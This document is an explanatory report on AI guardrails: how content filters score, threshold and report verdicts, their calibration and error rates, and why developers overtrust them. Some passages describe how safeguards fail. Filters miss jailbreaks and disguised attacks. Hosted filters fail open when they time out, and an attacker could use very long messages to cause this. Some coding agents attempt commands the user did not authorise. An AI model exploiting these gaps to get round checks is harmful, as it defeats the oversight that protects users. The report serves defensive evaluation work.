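# How the interface of AI safety tools affects developers' overreliance on automated guardrails

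## What is a guardrail, and what is the developer still supposed to check?

A guardrail is an automated check on an AI system's inputs, outputs or planned actions. It can block anything it classifies as unsafe. Companies that build products on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often run a guardrail as a separate component beside the main model. An integrator is a developer who builds a guardrail from another company or research group into an application.

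Guardrails make mistakes, so they need oversight, which means that people test the tool on their own data, choose its settings, review doubtful cases, and watch for failures. Overreliance means trusting a tool more than its accuracy warrants and therefore skipping useful checks. Many guardrails give only a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict and come with preset settings and thin documentation, which may lead developers to drop checks they should keep.

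Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website and adds a content filter. Most customers ask about card fees and lost passwords, but a few ask how to disguise the source of a deposit or try to trick the chatbot into ignoring its instructions. The filter reads each message and gives it a final label, called the verdict. A false alarm is a harmless message that the filter flags, such as a fraud victim's question about how money laundering works, and a miss is a harmful message that it passes. The bank could also screen the chatbot's replies, since an innocent-looking request sometimes produces a harmful answer, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out.

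### Four kinds of guardrail

A hosted moderation service requires the least work from the bank. The bank's program sends each message to a provider, whose classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, returns a judgement. OpenAI offers such a service for free, and Microsoft sells one called Azure AI Content Safety. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) explains that the classifier computes a risk score for the text, then judges the text unsafe and withholds it if the score is above a threshold.

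The bank could instead download a classifier, such as one of Meta's Llama Guard models, and run it on its own computers so that customers' messages stay in-house. Some downloadable classifiers are very small. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes one with 0.6 billion parameters that took 14.3 milliseconds on a typical message. It scores the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and returns the higher-scoring one without an explanation. The paper calls an "unsafe" result a triage signal, which leaves the surrounding application to decide whether to block, refuse or rewrite.

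A traditional classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, not from a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a language model that reads the developer's own policy along with the content and reasons about whether the content violates it. The bank could write a policy that allows questions about offshore accounts but prohibits requests to hide income, then revise the wording the next day without retraining the model. This method is slower and needs more computing power, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it.

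If the chatbot becomes an agent, a system that takes actions such as issuing refunds, guardrails can check those actions too. Microsoft lets developers on its Foundry platform place checks at four points: the user's message, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check on a coding agent's actions. A classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks commands that the user did not authorise. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

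### What stays with the integrator

Whichever kind the bank picks, someone has to choose the threshold or accept the product's default. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on Azure AI Content Safety gives the example of a children's game, which needs a stricter setting than a game for adults. With a single guardrail and a single score, lowering the threshold flags everything that was flagged before and usually more, so misses can only fall and false alarms can only rise.

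Anthropic's two-stage design shows a similar trade-off. The first stage, which leans towards blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage that checks flagged actions more carefully cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The false-alarm figure comes from 10,000 real actions, but the miss figure comes from only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, argue that every guardrail design faces this trade-off. That seems too strong, because a better classifier can reduce both errors at once. But an integrator who has already picked a product can mostly only adjust its threshold.

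To choose a sensible threshold, developers need to test the filter on their application's own traffic. Microsoft tells customers that no accuracy estimate applies to every use, and suggests starting with, for example, 50 rows or images per category. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. If the bank tries 50 harmful messages and the filter misses five, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 21%.

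The bank has a particular reason to use its own messages, because a general-purpose guardrail may miss a harmful request phrased in financial terms. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request amounts to asking for help with misrepresentation. On 2,275 test examples from finance, medicine and law, the paper's specialised guardrail beat WildGuard, a strong general one, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. The margin probably overstates the specialised guardrail's advantage, because its training data came from the same project as the test.

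A vendor's published figures are a poor substitute for such a test. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists one number for each category of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Each number summarises performance across all thresholds, on data available in September 2024. The document doesn't give the miss rate or false-alarm rate at the threshold the service uses to flag content.

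Microsoft recommends using its service to support human judgement rather than to automate the whole process, and OpenAI suggests that developers use the scores to route content to human reviewers. At the bank, an employee might read the borderline messages, whose scores fall close to the threshold. However, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) notes that privacy policies and contracts can forbid people to look at live traffic. The company then sees what its guardrail decides but has no direct way to find out whether the decisions are right.

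The integrator also has to handle errors. If the verdict is wrong, Microsoft advises the integrator to confirm the mistake in context, adjust the settings, add a list of blocked terms if harmful content got through, and report any errors that remain. The check may also never have run. OpenAI warns that its moderation result can contain an error message instead of scores, and the integrator has to write code for that case. If the bank's program carries on anyway, the guardrail "fails open", meaning the message goes through unchecked.

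Finally, the tool itself can change. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that policies that rely on particular scores may need recalibrating. A threshold the bank picked carefully in March may therefore produce different results in September, even though nobody at the bank has changed the code.

### The person who configures and the person who answers

Different people often do these jobs. The integrator may spend a few days reading the filter's documentation, trying some examples and choosing a setting, then move on to other work. A reviewer in the bank's compliance team may then spend every working day on the messages the filter flags. Microsoft's guidance also distinguishes "system owners", who evaluate the service, from content moderators, who need training to oversee it.

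The distinction matters for the evidence because most research on alarms studies people in the reviewer's position, such as pilots, plant operators and clinicians, who respond to one warning after another. The findings on automation bias (favouring an automated judgement over other evidence) and alarm fatigue (responding less after many warnings) come mainly from these groups. A reviewer who opens many flags learns how often they are wrong. The integrator hears more about harmless questions the filter blocked than about harmful requests it missed, because customers may well complain about being blocked but have good reason not to report a harmful request that got through.

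Some developers do both jobs. A programmer whose coding agent asks permission before each command answers warnings much as the compliance reviewer does, so findings about operators apply more readily to that programmer than to someone who sets a threshold once.

### What the error rates mean in daily use

To judge how far to trust a particular verdict, a developer needs to know how common harmful messages are, as well as how often the filter errs on harmful and on harmless messages. Let *p* be the share of messages that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. The miss rate is 1 − *c*.

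The positive predictive value, also known as precision, is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful:

PPV = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The negative predictive value is the share of passed messages that really are harmless:

NPV = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*))

Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 100,000 messages and 1% of them are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

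| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The filter flags 2,880 messages, of which 31% are harmful, and passes 97,120, of which 99.9% are harmless. Each figure can mislead. The compliance reviewer, who sees mostly false alarms, may conclude that the filter is bad, while the integrator, who sees almost entirely harmless messages, may conclude that it is excellent, even though it missed 100 of the 1,000 harmful messages.

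Ordinary use and spot checks of passed messages do little to correct the integrator's impression. A sample of 500 passed messages contains about half a miss on average, so someone who reads it has about a 60% chance of finding none. Even if the filter missed twice as many harmful messages, that chance would still be more than a third. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss at the original rate, the integrator would have to read about 2,900 passed messages. Running 500 messages already known to be harmful through the filter is much more efficient and should expose about 50 misses.

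Rare events generally lead to a low share of correct flags. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the same formula for precision and notes that, with *c* and *f* fixed, precision falls towards zero as the event becomes rarer. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) ranked an attacked session above a normal one about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it still produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions in the test were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all chosen to be difficult.

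### How accurate current guardrails are

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrails on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The harmful prompts came from S-Eval, which includes disguised attacks, and the harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Three large language models labelled each prompt by majority vote, and human annotators handled the cases where the models could not quote valid evidence. Each guardrail received an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged). A guardrail scores 100% only if it flags every harmful prompt and no harmless ones.

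The average F1 score on prompts was 75.75%. The first version of Llama Guard scored lowest, at 39.91%, and PolyGuard-8B highest, at 91.17%. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the harmless ones.

With those error rates, more than nine in ten of PolyGuard-8B's flags were right in the test, where 57% of the prompts were harmful. At the bank, where 1% of messages are harmful, the same rates would produce about 9,900 flags per 100,000 messages, and only 9% of those flags would be right. An integrator who used the test's F1 score to predict performance on the bank's traffic would be badly wrong, even if the guardrail's error rates stayed the same.

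A guardrail's score on one test may well not hold on another. In TRACE, the policy-reading model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 score of 86.96% on prompts. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, it scored 79.9% on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot. Faulkner and colleagues tested it on 13 datasets, many of them made up of attacks, and it missed 49% of the harmful inputs on average. The other two guardrails in their study missed 46% and 59%. These tests used different metrics and written policies, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is too wide for an integrator to ignore.

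Oblakov and colleagues tested fifteen guardrails in a single set-up and found the same instability. F1 scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 on prompts from Aegis-2.0, a public safety dataset, and from 0.18 to 0.61 on ToxicChat. Part of that drop may arise because only about 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts are toxic, and F1 includes precision, which tends to fall when harmful prompts are rare.

### The hypothesis

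Microsoft suggests in its guidance that interface design and severity levels can "help prevent over-reliance on system outputs". Microsoft cites no experiment, and its example is about moderators rather than integrators. For integrators, the hypothesis that presentation affects trust consists of three claims, any of which could be false.

1. The interface hides uncertainty. This fails if the product already reports usable scores and error rates and integrators can readily find them.
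2. Hidden uncertainty reduces checking. This fails if integrators skip tests for other reasons, such as a deadline or the lack of labelled data, and would skip them whatever the tool displayed. A bare verdict might even make a cautious developer test more.
3. The lost checks would have caught something. This depends heavily on the check. An integrator at the bank who never reads 500 passed messages has probably lost nothing, whereas one who never runs 500 known harmful messages through the filter has lost the chance to see about 50 misses.

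## What does the tool report, and what does it leave out?

Information, including how uncertain the guardrail was, can be lost at every step as a judgement passes from the model to the bank's own code. The model computes a score, and the vendor's software compares it with a threshold and returns a verdict. A wrapper library may translate the verdict into a common format. Finally, an if-statement in the bank's program blocks the message or lets it through.

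### From score to verdict

Suppose the bank runs Llama Guard 3 on its own computers. Llama Guard is a language model, and a language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw number called a logit. For the verdict, only the tokens "safe" and "unsafe" matter. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, convert the two logits, *s* and *u*, into a probability, where exp is the exponential function:

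P(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*s*) + exp(*u*))

For a question about moving savings abroad, Llama Guard might produce a logit for "unsafe" only 0.4 above the logit for "safe", which gives "unsafe" a probability of 60%. For a request for forged payslips, the gap might be 6 and the probability 99.8%. If the software always picks the more likely word, the output is "unsafe" in both cases, and the compliance reviewer can't tell that "unsafe" was only slightly more likely than "safe" in the first.

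The bank could recover the lost number because it has the model. *TWGuard* (2026) describes one way to do this, by converting the log-probability of the first word the guard writes back into a score. When the model runs on someone else's servers, the vendor controls whether those probabilities are available. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, read them from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but not from the newer gpt-5.4-mini, whose interface does not provide them.

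A guard can return more than a single word. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents one that returns a risk score from 0 to 100, so a strict application can block everything that scores 20 or higher, and a permissive one can block only what scores 60 or higher.

OpenAI's moderation service also returns scores. Its developer guide, *Moderation*, uses a frame from a war film as an example. The result contains an overall flag, plus a true-or-false flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. The frame is flagged for violence, which scores 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scores 0.38.

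The result includes a score and a verdict but not the threshold that connects them, so the developer has to guess it. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks about an image flagged for violence at a score of only 0.35. If the same version of the model produced both results, the threshold for violence is no higher than 0.35 and the threshold for graphic violence is above 0.37. A reply, apparently not from OpenAI staff, says that OpenAI doesn't publish these numbers.

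OpenAI recommends starting with the flag and then looking at the categories and scores. It tells developers to treat the scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision". Its sample code for checking a chatbot's replies comes in five programming languages, and four of the five samples print only the true-or-false flags. The interface therefore hides uncertainty only in part, because the service returns the scores but code copied from most of the samples doesn't use them. The samples are short demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of what finished applications do.

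### A zero that means "not checked"

OpenAI's service can check images for only six of its 13 categories. OpenAI says the other seven score 0 if a developer sends an image without text. One of the seven is sexual content involving minors. A photo-sharing site that monitors this score would see a reassuring 0 for every photo sent without text, whatever it showed.

The developer in the forum thread seems to have made this mistake. They were screening images and considered "zero tolerance" for harassment and for sexual content involving minors, with looser limits for violence and other sexual content. In the posted result, harassment and sexual content involving minors both score exactly 0. The service doesn't check images for either category, so the strict limits would never have blocked an image. A single post can't show how common this mistake is.

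A separate field in the result lists the types of input behind each category's score, and an empty list means that the service checked nothing for that category. A developer who looks for exact zeros instead can miss unchecked categories. In OpenAI's war-film example, the list for harassment is empty but the score is 0.0012, which looks like a real measurement of a very safe image.

### Severity is not confidence

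Microsoft's content filter for Azure OpenAI, its hosted version of OpenAI's models, rates text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft defines the levels by what the text contains. In the hate category, a slur quoted in a dictionary is "low", and a call for violence against a group is "high".

A severity level therefore doesn't show the integrator how confident the filter is. The filter may rate a dictionary entry "low" with high confidence. It may have very little confidence in its rating of a customer's message that says "I'm going to kill whoever designed this app", which could be a joke ("safe") or a threat ("high"). In both cases the integrator sees only the chosen level, not how close the alternatives were.

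OpenAI's score measures the model's confidence that the content belongs to a category, so a mild but unmistakable insult could score higher than a veiled death threat. A developer who moves from OpenAI to Azure and treats "medium" as a score of about 0.5 has confused severity with confidence.

The confusion matters most when the bank decides which messages its reviewers should read. If it wants them to see the doubtful ones, sending them everything that Azure labels "low" won't work, because many messages with that label are plainly mild and a doubtful message may have any label. Severity is useful for other decisions, such as whether to block a message or alert the police.

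For attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its instructions, Microsoft's filter reports only whether it detected an attack and whether it blocked the text. It doesn't return a severity or confidence level.

### One field for many tools

An integrator who wants to compare guardrails may use a wrapper library, which gives different tools the same interface. Mozilla.ai publishes one called any-guardrail. Mozilla.ai's *Types* describes the result format that all the library's guardrails share so that developers can swap one tool for another without changing their application's code. The main field, `valid`, is true or false. The score, the explanation and most of the other details can be empty.

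The wrapper for OpenAI's service keeps the scores but adds its own rule for failing content. According to *OpenAI Moderation*, another page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, `valid` is false if OpenAI flags the content or if the highest category score exceeds a threshold that the integrator can set. The threshold can therefore block more content, but it can't let through content that OpenAI has flagged. If the forum developer raised it from 0.5 to 0.9 to allow harmless pictures of skulls and weapons, the image that scored 0.35 would still fail. The same threshold applies to all 13 categories, so the developer couldn't use it to be strict about one kind of harm and relaxed about another.

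Two of the other wrappers return no score. In *Llama Guard*, Mozilla.ai lists the violated categories and the raw text among the outputs but says that the score stays empty. In *gpt-oss-safeguard*, it explains that the model produces a discrete verdict, not a calibrated probability. Suppose the bank sorts its review queue by OpenAI's scores and then switches to Llama Guard. If the code compares the empty score with a number, Python raises an error and the integrator finds out at once. If the code skips empty scores, the review queue stays empty without an error.

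Swapping guard models can also change how the tool handles an unreadable answer. The Llama Guard wrapper sets `valid` to true unless the model's text contains the word "unsafe", so an empty or garbled reply passes. The gpt-oss-safeguard wrapper sets `valid` to false when it can't find a verdict, and records that the reading failed. If a developer replaces gpt-oss-safeguard with Llama Guard, unreadable replies that used to fail will pass, even though the application's code hasn't changed.

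An ordinary `valid` also means different things for different models. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Mozilla.ai measured a false-alarm rate of 13% for Llama Guard and 44% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The integrator can't see this difference from the field itself.

Mozilla.ai's format preserves some distinctions. It separates scores from severity levels, and the OpenAI wrapper attaches OpenAI's full original response. Integrators can look in that response to see which categories the service checked, though the standard category fields can't record this.

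### The last line of code

The final step is the bank's own code, where a small misunderstanding can undo everything before it. Pydantic, a company that makes tools for the Python programming language, offers a toolkit for adding guardrails to agents. The integrator supplies a function that returns `True` to allow a message or `False` to block it. The function might be as short as this:

```python
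def check(prompt):
    return guard_model(prompt)   # returns "safe" or "unsafe"
```

Pydantic warns in *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* that a guardrail can let unsafe content through if its function returns text such as "safe" or "unsafe" instead of `True` or `False`. The toolkit then follows Python's rule that any non-empty text counts as true, so the guardrail treats both answers as a pass and never blocks anything.

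Ordinary use won't reveal the error, because harmless messages get through as they should. The opposite mistake is much easier to notice. OpenAI's flag is true when content looks harmful, whereas `True` means "allow" in Pydantic's toolkit, so a function that passed on OpenAI's flag unchanged would block almost every harmless message, and the bank would probably find out within the hour. Testing a single known harmful message would expose either mistake.

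As of December 2026, the toolkit shows a warning when a function returns text, and Pydantic plans to replace the warning with an error. This would change only the interface, not the guard model's accuracy, but developers could no longer miss the problem.

A "safe" verdict applies only to the text that the guardrail read. Pydantic warns that its input guardrail reads the user's prompt when a run begins, but not the web pages or files that an agent's tools fetch later. The integrator needs a separate tool guardrail for those. OpenAI's service checks what an agent sends to its tools and what it gets back, but not the tools' names or descriptions.

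### When the check does not run

The bank also needs to know what its program will do when the filter is down. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as of October 2024, said that if the filter was unavailable or too slow, the request would "still complete without content filtering".

A response that the filter had not checked looked almost the same as a successful one. It had the status code 200, the web's standard signal for success, and the usual marker showing why the model had stopped writing. When the filter blocked a reply, that marker read `content_filter`, so a program that showed the customer every reply not marked this way would also have shown the unchecked ones.

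Microsoft reported the failure, but in a separate error message that the integrator had to look for. In the company's examples, ordinary filter results appeared in a field named `content_filter_results`, while the error appeared in `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". Microsoft may have changed this since 2024, so an integrator should check with the company before relying on it.

Failing open adds little risk when failures are rare and random. Suppose the filter fails to run on 0.1% of the bank's 100,000 messages, at random. That leaves 100 messages unchecked, of which about one is harmful, while the working filter already misses 100 harmful messages. If the filter failed closed instead, 100 customers would get an error message. The tradeoff changes if failures come together, as in an outage that lasts all day. It also changes if an attacker discovers that very long messages make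 the filter time out, because most of the unchecked messages might then be harmful.

OpenAI leaves it to the integrator's code to handle a failed moderation check. If the moderation result contains an error instead of scores, a JavaScript program that reads the flag gets the value "undefined", which an if-statement treats as false, so the message passes. Four of OpenAI's five samples for checking replies first test for an error and stop the program if there is one. The fifth, in Ruby, prints whatever came back. In Pydantic's toolkit, an error inside the integrator's function stops the run, so the guardrail fails closed unless the integrator writes code to handle the error differently.

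A verdict can also arrive too late. Many chatbots show a reply word by word as the model writes it. OpenAI's moderation scores for that reply arrive only when it is complete, and the customer may have read it by then.

### Do the hidden scores deserve to be shown?

A vendor may help developers by omitting a guardrail's confidence scores if those scores are misleading. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a tool is well calibrated, about 80% of its verdicts at 80% confidence are correct.

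Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If group *m* contains *n*ₘ of the *N* verdicts, then:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose the bank checks 100 verdicts by hand.

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
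|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 5, or 11 percentage points. The tool is overconfident, since its average confidence is 85% but its accuracy is only 74%.

Calibrated scores would let the bank calculate a threshold instead of guessing one. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the bank should flag a message whenever the probability of harm is above 1 / (1 + *k*), which is 10% when *k* is 9.

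A guardrail with a low ECE can still miss harmful content. On the bank's traffic, where 1% of messages are harmful, a filter that called every message safe with 99% confidence would have an ECE of zero but catch no harmful messages. Of the five general-purpose language models that Hu ranked as content moderators, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful content.

Mozilla.ai describes OpenAI's scores as calibrated probabilities, but OpenAI's own guide describes them as the model's confidence, with higher values meaning more confidence, and gives no calibration figures. Liu and colleagues left such services out of their tests because the scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". An integrator who puts OpenAI's scores into the threshold formula is assuming that they are calibrated, which the guide doesn't support.

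### How well calibrated are guard models?

Liu and colleagues tested nine downloadable guard models on 12 public datasets. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When the models judged prompts, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. When they judged a chatbot's replies, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, including many that were wrong.

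Calibration was often worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. The guards could also be confident for poor reasons. The first Llama Guard gave a 75.5% probability of "safe" when the input was a single blank space, and 18.2% when it was just the word "unsafe".

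Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones still have the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on seven datasets. Llama Guard 3 had an average ECE of 9.5%, the newer Llama Guard 4 had 12.7%, and the largest Qwen3Guard had 13.8%. The researchers' own guard, which they trained partly to address this weakness, had the lowest average, 8.75%.

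A guard's ECE can vary widely between datasets, which an average doesn't show. The largest Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 3% on one set of chatbot replies and 27% on a set of prompts that OpenAI published. Two studies can also get different results for the same guard on the same dataset. Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 14.5% for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, while Lek and colleagues report 7.7%. They may have prompted the guard differently or grouped its scores differently. So an integrator can't treat a published ECE as a fixed property of the product.

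Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts to the guards a little at a time and found that the guards' confidence scores often jumped to near certainty when a suspicious phrase appeared. In one example, the phrase was "credit card details", and moving it within the sentence could reverse the verdict. A bank has reason to worry about this because its customers often mention their cards.

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Showing the probability of the verdict may not help much for these guards, because the reasoning may have already settled the answer. Running the guard again on the same input is another way to gauge its uncertainty. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, had one such guard redo its reasoning on the same inputs, and the verdict changed for 2.5% of the text inputs and 7.8% of the images. An integrator who runs the guard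 only once doesn't see this variation. But agreement between runs is weak evidence that a verdict is correct, since a guard can make the same mistake every time.

### Repairing the scores

The simplest fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling. The developer divides the logits by a number, called the temperature, before converting them into a probability. With a temperature of 3, the gap between the logits for the forged payslips request shrinks from 6 to 2, and its probability falls from 99.8% to 88%. The probability for the savings question falls from 60% to 53%. Both remain above 50%, so neither verdict changes.

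Contextual calibration corrects a different fault, a guard's lean towards one answer. The developer measures the lean by giving the guard an input with no content, such as a blank space, and then adjusts later answers to cancel it. The first Llama Guard gave a blank input 75.5% for "safe" and so 24.5% for "unsafe". If it gives a customer's message 70% for "safe" and 30% for "unsafe", dividing each figure by the matching one for the blank gives 0.93 and 1.22. Rescaling these to add up to one gives a 57% probability of "unsafe", so this method can change the verdict.

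In Liu and colleagues' tests, contextual calibration lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) for five of the six guards that judged prompts, usually by less than three percentage points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. When guards judged replies, the method raised the error for seven of nine. Temperature scaling lowered it for eight of those nine, but never by more than about three points.

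Hu found much larger gains, with temperature scaling cutting the ECE of six models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The difference probably comes partly from the data. Hu chose each temperature on half of a pooled collection and tested it on the other half, while Liu and colleagues chose theirs on one small dataset and applied it to others. The models also differed, since Hu's were general-purpose models and not specialised guards. The comparison suggests that the bank would gain the most from temperature scaling by choosing the temperature on its own labelled messages. It needs the same messages for testing, and an integrator who has skipped the test won't have them.

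Public datasets can't replace them, partly because they contain a far higher share of harmful content than the bank's messages do. Hu's collection was about half harmful, and Lek and colleagues' formula for turning their guard's score into a probability assumes the same balance. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on such a collection and gives a message a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of nine to one. At the bank, harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to one. If the bank's messages otherwise resemble those in the test, the odds become nine to 99, and the chance that the message is harmful is about 8%. A dashboard that showed "90% unsafe" would badly mislead the compliance reviewer, even though the guard had passed its calibration test.

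### Scores for sorting

Scores can rank messages sensibly even when they are useless as percentages. If the bank's reviewers have time for 200 messages a day, they only need to know which 200 are the most doubtful.

Hu tested this by setting aside the least confident half of the verdicts, as if for human review, and measuring the errors in the rest. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17% to 8%. For OLMo-2-7B, the model with the low ECE, it fell only from 32% to 25%. Temperature scaling can't improve these results because it doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence.

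Calibration matters again once the bank fixes a threshold for review. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a small guard that decides a case by itself when its confidence is above a set level and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. The developers chose the level on one set of data and tested the guard on unfamiliar kinds of input, including agents' actions. The calibrated version handled about three-quarters of the cases by itself. The uncalibrated version handled about two-fifths, which would have left reviewers with more than twice as many cases to read.

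When a guardrail gives no score, the integrator can try to add one. In CorrectGuard, Faulkner and colleagues had a second model read the message and the guardrail's verdict, then predict whether the verdict was right. For each of three guardrails, they tested the second model on datasets it had not learned from. The strongest version used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples. Its predictions about Granite Guardian, a small guardrail from IBM, were 84% accurate, although the guardrail's own verdicts were right only 58% of the time.

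That result is less surprising than it looks because, with only two possible verdicts, anyone who knows that one is wrong also knows the right answer. A checker that is 84% accurate can therefore serve as a guardrail with the same accuracy, and much of the gain may come from using a far more capable model. A bank with access to GPT-5.4 could ask it directly whether the message is harmful. GPT-5.4 also returned its judgements without probabilities, so the researchers had no score to sort by.

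The smaller checkers did produce scores, which ranked the verdicts usefully but were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.6% at best. An integrator who tolerated a 15% error rate could use the best checkers to accept between 37.5% and 52% of the guardrails' verdicts and would send the rest for review. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which verdicts to review, and warn against reading them as estimates of the guardrail's accuracy in production.

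## Why do people stop checking an automated judgement?

A guardrail's scores are useful only if somebody looks at them and acts on them. Research on pilots, plant operators and clinicians describes people failing to do this because they trust a tool too much or too little. People who trust it too much show automation bias, favouring an automated judgement even when correct evidence contradicts it, or complacency, monitoring a system less because it usually works. People who trust it too little respond slowly or not at all after many warnings, especially false ones, which is known as alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect.

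The bank could have both problems at once if its compliance reviewer starts dismissing flags without reading them and its integrator stops looking for misses.

### An aid that helps and harms

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

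Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six. Missing an event because the aid didn't announce it is an omission error, and following wrong instructions is a commission error.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Followed the aid's wrong instructions | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | – |
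| Correct responses on events the aid got right | 83.0 of 88 | 71.9 of 88 |
| Correct responses overall | 88.7 of 100 | 83.7 of 100 |

In the 1999 paper, students without the aid outperformed those with it on the six unannounced events but not over the session as a whole, although the abstract reports the result without that qualification. Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was silent or wrong. An integrator who installs a guardrail may likewise see fewer errors in total but some new ones that an unaided person would have caught. Whether that is an improvement depends on which errors are more serious.

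On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated it. Slides from the National Academies distinguish trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, and report that the two are often weakly correlated. A developer who claims to distrust a guardrail may therefore still not check its judgements.

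Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives Skitka's explanations for the errors: people like shortcuts, make less effort when they share a task, and tend to treat a computer as an authority. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining errors they already knew about.

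### Where attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both problems and argues that they overlap because both depend on attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. If an aid has been right many times, checking the gauges behind it rarely reveals anything new, so people turn to work that does need them. They are then not looking when the aid fails to report a problem, and they have no readings to compare with its advice when that advice is wrong.

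People may also make commission errors because they see the contrary evidence and discount it. An interface that puts the customer's message next to the guardrail's verdict might help if the compliance reviewer doesn't look at the message, but it would do little if the reviewer reads the message and defers to the verdict anyway.

Expertise offers limited protection. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure complacency. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely showed an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although they later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

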